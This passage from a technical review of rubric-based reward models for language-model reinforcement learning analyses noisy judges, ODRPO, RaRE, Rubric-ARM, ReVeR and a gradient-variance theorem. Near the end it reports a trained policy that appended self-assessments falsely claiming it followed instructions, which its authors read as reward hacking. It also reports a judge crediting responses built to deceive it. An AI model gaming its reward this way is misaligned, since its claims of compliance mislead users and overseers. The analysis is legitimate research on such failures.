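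They summarized the results with Kendall's $W$, which measures agreement between rankings. Each round of scoring ranks the eight responses, and each response's 16 ranks add up to a total. If the rounds agree, the totals lie far apart, and if the ranks are random, the totals are close together. With $M$ responses, $N$ rounds and no ties,

$$W = \frac{12S}{N^2(M^3 - M)}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their mean. $W$ is 1 when all the rankings match and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

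The median $W$ was 0.614, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between the rankings from any two rounds. Many prompts had much lower values. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs at least 0.9.

In the most extreme cases, the same response could score 2 in one round and 10 in another. The judge's instructions probably contributed to this. The judge had to give the lowest score to any response that broke a single requirement, such as factual accuracy, so a doubtful violation could move a response from near the top of the scale to the bottom. It also had to give its score without reasoning first.

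A low $W$ may mean that the judge is poor, or that the responses are too similar to rank. Eight responses from one model may be about equally good, and no judge can rank equal responses consistently. The average scores depended mainly on the prompt, which fits the second explanation. In either case, the advantages in GRPO would largely reflect noise.

### Limiting the damage from one bad score

Patel and colleagues' remedy, also called ODRPO, replaces each score with a series of yes-or-no questions: is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10? It calculates an advantage for each question and adds them up:

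$$A_i = \sum_k w^{(k)} \, \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mu^{(k)}}{\sigma^{(k)}}, \qquad r_i^{(k)} = \mathbb{I}[r_i \geq k]$$

Here $\mu^{(k)}$ and $\sigma^{(k)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's answers to question $k$, and $w^{(k)}$ is the question's weight. "Gini" weights emphasize thresholds that about half the group passes. "Gini-Median" weights also reduce the influence of thresholds below the group's median score. Both give some extra weight to higher thresholds.

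Scoring a response that deserves a 7 as an 8 changes the answer to only one question, while scoring it as a 1 changes six answers. Suppose a group of eight responses deserves five 8s and three 7s, but the judge gives one of the 7s a 1. The table shows the advantages, rescaled in each row to a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Five 8s | Two correctly scored 7s | The 7 misread as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
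| GRPO without the mistake | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| GRPO | +0.50 | +0.06 | −2.60 |
| ODRPO, equal weights | +0.46 | +0.15 | −2.62 |
| ODRPO, Gini | +0.56 | −0.15 | −2.52 |
| ODRPO, Gini-Median | +0.67 | −0.56 | −2.26 |

In GRPO, one mistake lowers the group mean so far that the two other 7s rise slightly above average. Splitting the score into thresholds does not fix this by itself. The Gini weights make the 7s' advantage negative again, and the Gini-Median weights bring it closer to the correct value. Every method still penalizes the misread response far too heavily.

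With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, the Gini-Median version averaged 48.1 over three benchmarks, compared with 46.9 for GRPO. ODRPO with equal weights reached 47.8 even though it gives little protection against a large error, so resistance to such errors may not explain most of the gain. The improvement is also small. The win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 questions rose by 1.2 points, which is less than the sampling error of a single win rate, about 1.7 points.

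The paper's headline figure of 14.8% is a relative gain over MaxRL, from 14.2 to 16.3, on a test of factual grounding. MaxRL is an algorithm that divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation.

The training curves suggest a larger difference in stability. GRPO's reward crashed about 60% of the way through the single pass over the data, while the ODRPO runs did not crash similarly. Patel and colleagues attribute the crash to policy collapse, but the curves cannot show whether noisy scores caused it.

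They also argue that with three or more reward levels, GRPO's average update need not be the gradient of any single objective, so training could in theory cycle instead of improving steadily. Splitting the score into thresholds restores such an objective, but they acknowledge that the Gini-Median weights and the batch normalization used in their experiments break this guarantee.

Taking more scores per response helped only a little without ODRPO. Using the most common of 16 scores raised MaxRL's AlpacaEval win rate from 53.2% to 54.6%. ODRPO's Gini-Median version reached 57.2% with one score and 59.8% with 32. Averaging the scores might have worked better for MaxRL than taking the most common one. If a judge is split about evenly between 2 and 10, the most common score can be either, but the mean is near 6.

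### When two judges disagree

Repeating the grading with one judge cannot reveal errors that the judge makes every time. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested for such errors by training Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges and the same medical rubrics. The trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on the English part of HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training.

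The policies also differed in response length. On a 1,000-question subset, the average response grew from 1,610 characters before training to 3,016 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge and 4,742 with gpt-oss-120b.

Averaging two judges' scores worked less well than using the better judge alone. A policy trained on the mean of Gemini's and DeepSeek-V3.1's scores reached 0.307, compared with 0.296 for Gemini alone and 0.338 for DeepSeek alone. Averaging can cancel independent noise, but when one judge is more biased, it also brings that judge's bias into the reward.

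Their method, RaRE, makes two changes to the average. One is to use the judge's uncertainty. Instead of taking a single score from 1 to 5, RaRE reads the probability that the judge gives to each score, then calculates the mean rating $E$ and the variance $V$. This gives the judge's average rating in one call instead of estimating it from repeated samples. When RaRE combines judges, each has a weight of

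$$c = \frac{1}{1 + V}$$

Suppose one judge gives a 90% probability to a score of 4 and 10% to 3. Its mean is 3.9 and its weight is 0.92. Another judge is split equally between 1 and 5, so its mean is 3 and its weight is 0.2. The weighted average is 3.74, compared with 3.45 for a plain average. A judge that is confidently wrong still gets a high weight.

The other change is to ignore responses on which the judges strongly disagree. RaRE sets the reward for each of these responses to the mean reward of the remaining ones, which gives it an advantage of zero. With Gemini and DeepSeek, this affected only about 5% of responses but raised the policy's score from 0.307 to 0.347.

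Confidence weighting without this step scored 0.330 with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, lower than DeepSeek alone. The best RaRE version scored 0.364, but Liu and colleagues tried several disagreement thresholds and reported the best result, which may inflate this score. In science, RaRE scored 0.412 on half of GPQA-Diamond and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference of less than one question.

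### Training on corrupted rubrics

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of bad rubrics by damaging good ones. They made five altered versions of physicians' rubrics from HealthBench, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on each. The results below come from ordinary GRPO, without showing the policy any criteria.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench subset | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
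| None (untrained policy) | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Original | 52.0 | 56.5 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 56.2 |
| Ambiguous criteria added | 43.7 | 55.6 |
| Half the criteria removed | 43.2 | 54.8 |
| High and low weights swapped | 8.4 | 42.6 |
| Every weight negated | 4.3 | 38.2 |

Training with the ambiguous criteria kept about 70% of the HealthBench gain and most of the gain on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark. Training with the negated weights made the policy far worse than it was before training. Negating every weight reverses the sign of each advantage without changing its size, so this reward is as consistent as the original but trains the policy to do the opposite of what the physicians wanted.

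Swapping high and low weights was almost as harmful. These rubrics give negative points for faults, so the swap probably gave some faults positive points.

This comparison does not prove that bias is always worse than noise, because negation reversed every criterion, whereas the ambiguous criteria were added to rubrics that kept all the original ones. Removing half the criteria also introduced bias, because the reward ignored some requirements, but did about as much damage as adding ambiguity. The direction of a bias evidently matters, since a policy can still improve on the requirements that remain after others are removed, but not on requirements it is rewarded for violating.

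The experiment also provides little evidence about how much rubrics vary when they are regenerated for the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues altered each rubric before training and kept it fixed, so it had the same flaws every time its prompt was repeated.

### Filtering groups with too little spread

Kan and colleagues address near-ties by setting every advantage in a group to zero if the standard deviation of its rewards is below 0.05. In the normalization example above, this would discard the group with a standard deviation of 0.014 and keep the one at 0.283. The filter checks each group as training proceeds, so a skipped prompt can contribute later if its responses become more varied.

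Without the filter, the average reward stayed high early in training and then collapsed late in the run. Responses suddenly became much longer. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, drifted upwards and then collapsed. With the filter, the reward stayed within a narrow range, response length stayed under control, and entropy changed smoothly.

A smooth start did not show that training was safe. GRPO's crash in the ODRPO experiment and the fall in reward during RM-R1's cold-start run also came well after the beginning. These failures are easier to explain by a gradual loss of useful differences within groups, or by damage that builds up over many updates, although the problems with an unreliable judge may be most obvious at the start.

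Kan and colleagues provide indirect evidence about text policies, since they trained an image judge whose reward came from a fixed formula comparing its scores with reference scores. Regrading the same output would have given the same reward, so their result shows that magnifying trivial differences can destabilize training even without a noisy grader.

A noisy grader also makes the filter less reliable, because noise increases the spread of the rewards. If the judge's scores for the same response vary by 0.2 between gradings, a group of equally good responses will usually pass the 0.05 threshold. The filter can also discard small but real differences, so a sensible threshold depends on how much the judge's scores vary between gradings.

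Filtering also wastes the responses in the groups it skips. Kim and colleagues instead make such prompts harder. Before each pass over the data, a "tutor" model compares two of the policy's responses to a prompt. If it judges them indistinguishable in quality, it adds a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric.

A small Qwen3 policy trained this way averaged 52.0 on instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 50.5 when the prompts and rubrics were fixed. Adapting only the rubrics gave 51.0. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that a better rubric cannot separate responses that are equally good.

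*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani et al., 2026) reduces ties by giving partial credit for each criterion. It also excludes prompts with very small rubrics because they provide little to learn from.

### Matching the remedy to the source

| Source of the problem | Direct remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
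| The judge's verdicts on one rubric vary | Average several verdicts or use the judge's score probabilities | Errors that the judge makes every time |
| Some rubrics are harsher than others | Share one rubric across the group | Differences in what the rubrics reward |
| Rubrics reward different things | Average over several rubrics, or cache one and reuse it | Requirements that the rubrics omit |
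| Different judges have different biases | Ignore responses on which the judges strongly disagree | Biases that the judges share |
| The rewards in a group are nearly equal | Filter the group out | Noise large enough to pass the filter |
| The rewards in a group are exactly equal | Give partial credit or make the prompt harder | Errors in the rubric or judge |

Sharing a rubric takes the least compute of these changes. If one judge call covers a whole rubric, scoring a group of eight responses takes eight generator calls and eight judge calls with separate rubrics, but one generator call and eight judge calls with a shared rubric. Averaging over four shared rubrics takes four generator calls and 32 judge calls, which may be worthwhile if rubrics for the same prompt often rank the responses differently.

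Xu and colleagues cache rubrics while training their judge, so that changes in the criteria do not add to the variance of the judge's updates. To justify training the judge first, they split the variance of the generator's gradient in a similar way.

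## Training the judge before the rubric generator

Training a rubric generator by reinforcement learning requires a way to score its rubrics. One way is to have a judge apply each rubric to a preference pair and check whether its verdict matches the label, but these scores are only as reliable as the judge. Xu and colleagues therefore train the judge first in Rubric-ARM, their system for comparing a policy's responses with a reference response.

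### One objective for two models

Rubric-ARM consists of two copies of Qwen3-8B, one that writes rubrics and one that judges. Both learn from preference pairs, and both earn reward when the judge's verdict matches the label. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $b$ is the rubric, $o$ is the verdict and $o^*$ is the label, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta_g,\,\theta_j} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{I}[o = o^*]\,\big], \qquad b \sim \pi_g(\cdot \mid x), \quad o \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid x, y_1, y_2, b)$$

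where $\theta_g$ and $\theta_j$ are the parameters of the generator $\pi_g$ and the judge $\pi_j$. Under this objective, a rubric is good if it leads this particular judge to the right verdict.

Training starts with a supervised warm-up on synthetic rubrics and judgments, much like the training of Rubric-RM, which ends at that point. The reinforcement learning stage uses the general-domain part of the OpenRubrics dataset that Liu and colleagues built. Xu and colleagues divide this data into equal parts with no overlap and run three rounds, each on its own part. A round works as follows:

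1. The generator writes one rubric for each prompt, and the trainer stores it.
2. The judge trains with GRPO. It writes seven judgments of each pair using the stored rubric, with the two responses in random order.
3. The trainer freezes the judge.
4. The generator trains with GRPO. It writes six rubrics for each prompt, and the frozen judge uses each one to judge the pair once. A rubric earns 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

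The generator learns from a pair only if the judge gets it right with some of the generator's rubrics and wrong with others. If a pair is so easy that the judge gets it right with all six rubrics, every rubric gets the same reward and the advantages are all zero, which is called advantage collapse.

In step 4, the judge uses greedy decoding, so a given rubric always leads to the same verdict. This removes the judge's sampling noise from the generator's reward, but it also means that a rubric that would lead to the right verdict in 55% of sampled judgments can earn the same reward as one that would do so in 95%.

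The judge's own reward in step 2 has two parts, one for the right verdict and one for following the right format. The format requires the judge to identify a "gatekeeper" criterion, the most important requirement that it can check objectively, such as a word limit. The judge must then explain how each response does on every criterion before justifying its choice and naming a winner. When all seven judgments follow this format, they receive the same format reward, which cancels out in GRPO. The format reward therefore affects training only when some judgments skip a step, and it mainly discourages the judge from doing so.

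A judge can format its output correctly without basing its verdict on the rubric. If the stored rubric for a prompt is poor, the judge can still earn full reward by working out which response is better on its own and writing explanations to fit. A judge that learned to do this would score well on benchmarks but give the generator almost no useful feedback, because good and bad rubrics would lead to the same verdict. One could test for this directly by giving the trained judge a rubric from an unrelated prompt and measuring how far its accuracy falls. Xu and colleagues do not report such a test.

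### Why simultaneous updates give each model a moving target

Suppose the generator can write one of two rubrics for the sales email that should be as short as possible. One sets a limit of 100 words, and the other asks for engaging language. The table shows how often each might lead the judge to prefer the better email, before and after the judge learns to count words.

| Rubric | Judge before the update | Judge after the update |
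|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | 50% | 90% |
| Engaging language | 60% | 60% |

With the earlier judge, GRPO makes the generator less likely to write the word limit, even though it is the better criterion. If both models train at once, the generator may stop writing word limits just as the judge learns to apply them. The rubrics the judge has trained on also become less common as the generator changes.

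Freezing one model gives the other a fixed target during each phase. Training the judge first also means the generator's first updates depend on a judge closer to the one in the right-hand column. The target still changes between phases because each judge update changes which rubrics work best.

Training can be stable even with a moving target. The judge and the rubric generator share an objective, unlike opponents in a game, so small simultaneous steps along the exact gradient would improve it, as they do when a developer trains all the layers of one network together. Problems arise if the steps are too large or the gradient estimates are too noisy. Xu and colleagues offer a theorem about gradient variance to support their schedule, but it would take experiments to show how much simultaneous updates hurt in practice.

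Rubric-ARM also compares its alternating training to expectation-maximization, a statistical method for fitting a model with hidden variables, with the rubric as the hidden variable. One phase makes useful rubrics more probable given the current judge, and the other improves the judge given the current rubrics. In exact expectation-maximization, no step can reduce the likelihood of the data. GRPO takes approximate steps based on random samples, so Rubric-ARM does not have that guarantee.

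### What Rubric-ARM achieved

Across the ten test sets that Xu and colleagues used, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 and Rubric-RM averaged 70.1. Rubric-ARM scored 0.5 to 9.6 points higher on each. Its average was also higher than Rubric-RM's with a majority vote over five judgments (73.0) and slightly higher than that of the best 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 (74.0). On a creative writing benchmark that neither system had trained on, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2 and Rubric-RM scored 60.3.

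Both systems use the same base model, so the 4.7-point gain is a fair estimate of what the whole reinforcement learning stage adds. It doesn't show how much came from a better generator, because Xu and colleagues do not report a version that trains only the judge.

An example from Xu and colleagues suggests that judging matters a great deal. A user asks for exactly two paragraphs about the file-storage program Nextcloud, containing the keywords "cloud storage" and "open-source". Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM both write criteria for the paragraph count and the keywords. Rubric-RM's judge then counts three paragraphs in the better response, which has two, and picks the response that lacks "open-source". Xu and colleagues suggest that the rubric confused the judge, perhaps because it had twelve criteria where Rubric-ARM's had eight. But the rubric included the correct two-paragraph rule, and the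 judge miscounted.

Shorter rubrics also save time. Rubric-ARM judged 100 prompts in 33.5 seconds, compared with 105 for Rubric-RM and 260 for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Speed matters in online training, which needs new judgments at every step.

Xu and colleagues tested Rubric-ARM as an online reward by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO:

| Reward used in training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average |
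|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 28.2 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 46.8 |
| RM-R1 | 78.4 | 30.6 | 53.2 | 42.7 | 52.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 81.0 | 34.8 | 56.2 | 44.8 | 55.4 |

The average gives equal weight to IFEval, IFBench (another test of following precise instructions) and the mean of the two AlpacaEval scores. Rubric-ARM's lead over RM-R1 is spread fairly evenly across the three. But about 60% of its gain over the untrained policy comes from AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose by 22.7 points. After correcting for response length, the rise was only 8.6 points, so longer responses probably account for much of the uncorrected rise.

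The online experiment did not include Rubric-RM, so it cannot show whether alternating reinforcement learning produced a better reward than supervised training alone. In offline training with iterative direct preference optimization, the policy averaged 53.4 across Arena-Hard (difficult user prompts with a model as judge) and AlpacaEval when trained with Rubric-ARM, and 51.3 with Rubric-RM.

### Does the order matter?

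Xu and colleagues tested the order by training the generator first in each round, which lowered the average from 74.8 to 72.4. They conclude that a stronger judge gives the generator a less noisy signal. The results for individual benchmarks make this conclusion less certain. In the table, a positive difference means that training the judge first scored higher.

| Benchmark | Judge first | Generator first | Difference | Difference with five votes |
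|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, Precise IF | 41.9 | 24.4 | +17.5 | +6.8 |
| PPE-IFEval | 70.8 | 67.3 | +3.5 | +4.2 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 79.6 | 76.3 | +3.3 | +4.2 |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 89.4 | 86.1 | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| InfoBench | 86.1 | 84.1 | +2.0 | +2.7 |
| IFBench | 65.9 | 64.6 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| FollowBench | 85.7 | 85.9 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| RM-Bench, Chat | 69.2 | 69.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
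| HelpSteer3 | 69.8 | 71.8 | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| RewardBench, Chat | 89.4 | 93.2 | −3.8 | −3.7 |
| **Average** | **74.8** | **72.4** | **+2.4** | **+1.3** |

Precise IF, a test of following exact instructions, accounts for about 1.75 of the 2.4 points gained by training the judge first. On the other nine benchmarks, the average gain is 0.8 points, and training the generator first gives better results on four of them.

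The gap on Precise IF also shrinks from 17.5 points to 6.8 when the judge votes five times, so most of it seems to come from inconsistent verdicts in the generator-first version. This fits the idea that training the judge first makes its verdicts more consistent. But on most of the other benchmarks, voting helps the generator-first version no more than it helps the standard one, so the extra inconsistency appears mainly on Precise IF.

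Removing the format reward had nearly the same effect. The average fell to 72.6 and Precise IF to 25.6, although using five votes brought Precise IF back up to 43.8. Since two quite different changes each lowered Precise IF by about 17 points, single verdicts on it may be easy to disrupt, so the benchmark is weak evidence about the order of training.

Swapping the order also changes which model trains last. Both schedules alternate three judge phases with three generator phases, but the standard one ends with the generator adapting to the final judge, and the swapped one ends with the judge adapting to the final generator. The 2.4-point difference could therefore come from the end of training rather than the beginning. Testing both versions after every phase would help separate these effects.

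Xu and colleagues report one result for each version, without repeating training with different random seeds, so the variation between runs is unknown. They do not show how either model's reward changed during training, where instability would appear. They also do not include a run that updates both models at once. Their results therefore show that the alternating schedule can work, but not that it is more stable than the simultaneous updates it was designed to avoid.

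### Training the judge on verdicts from several models

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* takes the rubric generator out of the training loop. Several frontier models each propose a rubric for every prompt in advance, and another step merges the proposals into one list. The Huawei researchers then train a judge and use it to train a policy that answers questions about images.

The judge trains on responses to the kinds of questions the policy will face. Several frontier models grade each response, and the median credit for each criterion becomes the label. If three models give 1, 0.5 and 0, the label is 0.5. This limits the effect of a single bad grade, but it does not correct mistakes that most of the graders share.

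For a criterion with a checkable answer, the judge only extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the target. If a response says that a clock shows quarter past six in the evening, the judge extracts 18:15. The judge cannot see the target because it might copy the target instead of reading the response. It cannot see the image either, because it might fill in an answer that the response never gave. For the remaining criteria, the judge compares the response with a written reference and gives credit of 0, 0.5 or 1.

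The training set has about 18,000 responses with roughly three criteria each. During reinforcement learning, the judge earns reward for valid formatting and for matching the extracted values and median credits. On 1,000 held-out responses, its accuracy was as follows:

| Judge | Criteria graded correctly | Whole responses graded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.7% | 51.9% |
| Supervised training | 94.3% | 85.5% |
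| Reinforcement learning | 95.0% | 87.3% |

Supervised training can provide most of the improvement. The untrained judge often chose the wrong way to grade a criterion, such as giving a credit when it should have extracted a value, and supervised training eliminated that error. The 95% figure measures agreement with the frontier models, which may differ from the judge's actual accuracy.

Accuracy on ordinary responses is also a poor measure of how easily a policy could exploit the judge. In a test on 1,000 responses written to be faulty, the judge gave undeserved credit to 18.0% of those designed to deceive it and 11.5% of those that discussed the problem without giving a final answer. When the judge checked the answers itself instead of passing them to a program, these rates rose to 21.2% and 15.1%, although its accuracy on ordinary responses was slightly higher (95.3%).

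Training Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with rubric rewards on each of three datasets produced average scores of 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 across 15 visual benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for rewards based on the final answer. The model scored 73.5 before this training. With final-answer rewards, scores on many benchmarks leveled off or fell as training continued, while with rubric rewards they usually stayed up longer. For both methods, the best checkpoint was chosen using the same 15 benchmarks, so all the trained scores are somewhat optimistic.

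These results support the whole system, but they don't isolate the benefit of training the judge first. Measuring that benefit would require a comparison with a policy trained using the untrained judge. The method also depends on access to several frontier models, although they don't have to grade responses during policy training. *Alternating Pointwise Rubric Reward Modeling* (2026) adapts alternating training to a judge that scores one response at a time. It argues that relying on frontier models for rubrics and judgments makes rewards expensive and hard to control.

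### ReVeR keeps the judge fixed

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) also finish training the judge before they apply reinforcement learning to the generator, but they don't train the judge again afterward. Both had worked on Rubric-ARM. Their new system, ReVeR, uses two 4-billion-parameter models, and its judge can run short Python programs to check requirements such as word counts.

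The judge scores each response separately. It gives each hard rule a 0 or 1 and each principle a score from 0 to 100. If $h$ is the number of hard rules that the response satisfies and $\bar{p}$ is its average score on the principles, the total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The second term is always less than 1, so a response that satisfies more hard rules always scores higher, and the principles matter only when two responses satisfy the same number.

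In one test, a user asks for a college recommendation that contains the letter "p" at least 15 times. Response A has 16 and response B has 13. ReVeR's judge counts the letters with a program and gives A a total score of 3.10 and B 2.00. Rubric-ARM's rubric includes the same requirement, but its judge chooses B in all three repeats, whichever response comes first, so swapping the responses or taking more votes would not fix the error.

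The training data comes from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It writes a rubric from the prompt alone, then grades the preferred and rejected responses separately, without seeing the label. Liu and Wang keep the rubric and both judgments only if the preferred response scores higher, which it did for 30,310 of 41,388 pairs. This avoids a weakness of RM-R1's corrected examples, where the model that wrote the reasons already knew the verdict. Liu and Wang still use the labels to choose which examples to keep, so biases in the preferences can affect the training set.

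After both models have learned to imitate these examples, the generator trains with GRPO on about 7,100 more pairs. It writes five rubrics per prompt, and each rubric receives a reward of 1 if the fixed judge scores the preferred response higher than the other, and 0 if the judge scores it lower or the two tie.

### Better discrimination with less faithful rubrics

Liu and Wang used ReVeR's accuracy on 11 sets of preference pairs to measure discrimination. To measure fidelity, they compared its rubrics with expert-written rubrics for the same prompts. Precision is the share of generated criteria that match an expert criterion, recall is the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric covers, and F1 combines the two into one score.

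| Measure | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, one judgment | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Preference accuracy, five judgments | 73.5 | 73.8 |
| F1 against expert rubrics, chat | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| F1 against expert rubrics, instruction following | 46.3 | 38.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy by one point, or 0.3 points with five judgments, while agreement with the experts fell by 5 to 8 points. Both versions were more accurate than Rubric-ARM, which scored 66.3 on the same pairs, and their rubrics were closer to the experts'. Experts might accept many criteria that they did not write, so an F1 below 50 does not mean that most of the criteria are bad. The drop in agreement is more informative because the prompts and expert rubrics were the same before and after reinforcement learning.

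The way ties are scored explains much of the change. When two responses satisfy the same hard rules, a rubric with no principles produces a tie and earns no reward. Adding a principle that favors the right response only half the time, which is no better than chance, raises the generator's expected reward from 0 to 0.5.

This is close to what happened on the instruction-following prompts. The share of hard rules fell from 66% to 53%, and ties fell from 4.1% of pairs to 1.4%. After reinforcement learning, the judge was right on 77.1% of the pairs that hard rules decided but only 46.5% of those that principles decided. Principles did somewhat better across the full set of benchmarks, where they favored the preferred response in 58% to 59% of the pairs tied on hard rules.

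The generator also dropped some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added general ones, such as accuracy. A rubric without the Spanish requirement can still rank two existing responses correctly if both are in Spanish, but as a reward it would not discourage a policy from answering in English.

The less faithful rubrics did not clearly produce a worse policy. When Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, its average score on instruction-following and chat benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 56.6 with the imitation-trained generator, and to 57.4 with the generator further trained by reinforcement learning. With direct preference optimization, the imitation-trained generator led to the higher average, 57.9 versus 57.4. They trained each policy once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

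### A second test of Rubric-ARM as an online reward

Liu and Wang tested the older systems with the same GRPO setup. The policy trained with Rubric-RM averaged 55.1, while the one trained with Rubric-ARM averaged 51.8, below the untrained policy's 53.9. Rubric-ARM was the worse reward even though it judged preference pairs more accurately.

| Benchmark | Untrained policy | Trained with Rubric-ARM |
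|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 52.9 | 62.0 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| IFEval | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| MulDimIF (prompts with several constraints) | 51.7 | 39.3 |

The trained policy ended 133 of its 541 IFEval responses with a summary or self-assessment, and in 56 of those it explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions. The untrained policy ended 10 responses this way and made that claim once. Rubric-ARM's judge has no tools, so it can check such a claim only by reading the response. Liu and Wang consider the pattern consistent with reward hacking. The added text sometimes broke the instructions that the policy claimed to have followed. On IFEval's looser scoring, which also tests each response without its first or last line, the share of prompts answered correctly was 12 percentage points higher than under strict scoring.

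This result conflicts with Xu and colleagues' experiment, in which Rubric-ARM raised the same base model's IFEval score from 77.3 to 81.0. The training settings may explain part of the difference. Liu and Wang used twice the learning rate and one-tenth the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, so their policy had more freedom to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Neither team tested this explanation by varying the settings.

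## Does gradient variance explain why the judge should go first?

Xu and colleagues also defend their training order with a theorem. According to the theorem, chance affects the generator's updates more than the judge's. They infer from this that the judge should train first.

The algebra is correct, but it leaves out the mean that GRPO subtracts from every reward. The theorem also compares the generator with the judge, but the choice of order depends on how the generator's updates change when the judge improves. Examining that change gives a better argument for training the judge first.

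### The theorem and its premises

Each training step uses a gradient estimate calculated from sampled outputs. Averaging over all possible samples gives the true gradient, and the variance measures how widely single estimates scatter around it:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 - \|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2$$

Here $\hat g$ is the estimate, and the double bars give the length of a vector, or its norm.

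For one prompt $x$ and one preference pair, let $p(b)$ be the probability that the judge reaches the right verdict with rubric $b$. The reward $R$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The theorem also uses the direction in which training moves each model's parameters:

- $u_g(b) = \nabla_{\theta_g} \log \pi_g(b \mid x)$ makes the generator more likely to write rubric $b$.
- $u_j(b) = \nabla_{\theta_j} \log \pi_j(o^* \mid c, b)$ makes the judge more likely to give the correct verdict $o^*$ after its written reasoning $c$.

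Each estimate is the reward multiplied by the direction for what the model has just written, so a wrong verdict produces no update. With the rubric fixed, the judge's estimate is therefore $u_j(b)$ with probability $p(b)$ and zero otherwise. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_j \mid b) = p(b)\,(1-p(b))\,\|u_j(b)\|^2$$

The generator's estimate depends on chance in two ways, because both the rubric and the verdict can vary:

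$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_g) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\big[p(b)(1-p(b))\|u_g(b)\|^2\big]}_{\text{uncertain verdicts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_b\big(p(b)\,u_g(b)\big)}_{\text{differences between rubrics}}$$

This is the same split as for the variance of one response's reward, applied to gradients.

To compare the two models, Xu and colleagues assume that the generator's gradient is not too short relative to the judge's:

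$$\frac{\|u_g(b)\|}{\|u_j(b)\|} > \sqrt{\frac{1-p(b)}{1-p(b)+C\,p(b)}}, \qquad C = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_b(p(b)\,u_g(b))}{\mathbb{E}_b[p(b)^2\|u_g(b)\|^2]}$$

They take $C$ to lie between 0 and 1 and treat it as a measure of how much the generator is exploring. A positive $C$ makes the right-hand side less than 1, so the generator's gradient can be somewhat shorter than the judge's. Under this assumption, the theorem states that

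$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_g) > \mathbb{E}_b\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_j \mid b)\big]$$

The proof is short. Subtracting the judge's variance from the generator's and collecting terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_b\Big[p(b)\big\{\|u_g(b)\|^2(1-p(b)+C\,p(b)) - \|u_j(b)\|^2(1-p(b))\big\}\Big]$$

Squaring and rearranging the assumption shows that the expression in braces is positive for every rubric. The assumption therefore does nearly all the work.

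Finally, Xu and colleagues use the theorem to justify training the judge first. They argue that the generator's early updates are mostly noise, while a fixed rubric keeps this noise out of the judge's training and gives the judge a stable target.

### A worked example

Suppose the generator writes one of two rubrics with equal probability. The judge is right 90% of the time with the strong rubric and 50% of the time with the weak one.

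Each model has one trainable logit, a number that the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns into a probability. The generator's logit sets the probability that it produces the strong rubric. The judge's logit plus a fixed offset for each rubric sets the judge's probability of being right, so $u_j(b) = 1-p(b)$.

| Rubric | $p$ | $u_g$ | $p\,u_g$ | $u_j$ | Judge's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.45 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
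| Weak | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

The generator's variance has two sources. Uncertain verdicts contribute 0.0425, which is the average of $p(1-p)$, 0.17, multiplied by $0.5^2$. Differences between rubrics contribute 0.1225, because the values +0.45 and −0.25 each lie 0.35 from their mean. The total is 0.165, about five times the judge's average of 0.0317.

The assumption holds here. Since $C$ is 0.92, the ratio of norms must exceed 0.33 for the strong rubric, where it is 5, and 0.72 for the weak rubric, where it is 1.

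However, "differences between rubrics" is a misleading name for the larger part of the generator's variance. If the judge were perfect with both rubrics, they would be equally useful, yet $p\,u_g$ would be +0.5 or −0.5 and this part would contribute 0.25. The generator's variance would be higher than before the judge improved. This happens because a raw reward of 1 always makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote, so the generator's logit moves up or down depending on which rubric it sampled.

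### Subtracting the mean reward

GRPO avoids most of this movement by subtracting the group's mean reward. Xu and colleagues describe the subtraction in their appendix, but their theorem covers estimates without it.

In the example, the generator's mean reward is 0.7. Subtracting it turns the average rewards for the two rubrics into +0.2 and −0.2. Multiplying these by +0.5 and −0.5 respectively gives +0.1 for both rubrics, so the differences between them no longer contribute any variance. The uncertain verdicts still contribute 0.0425.

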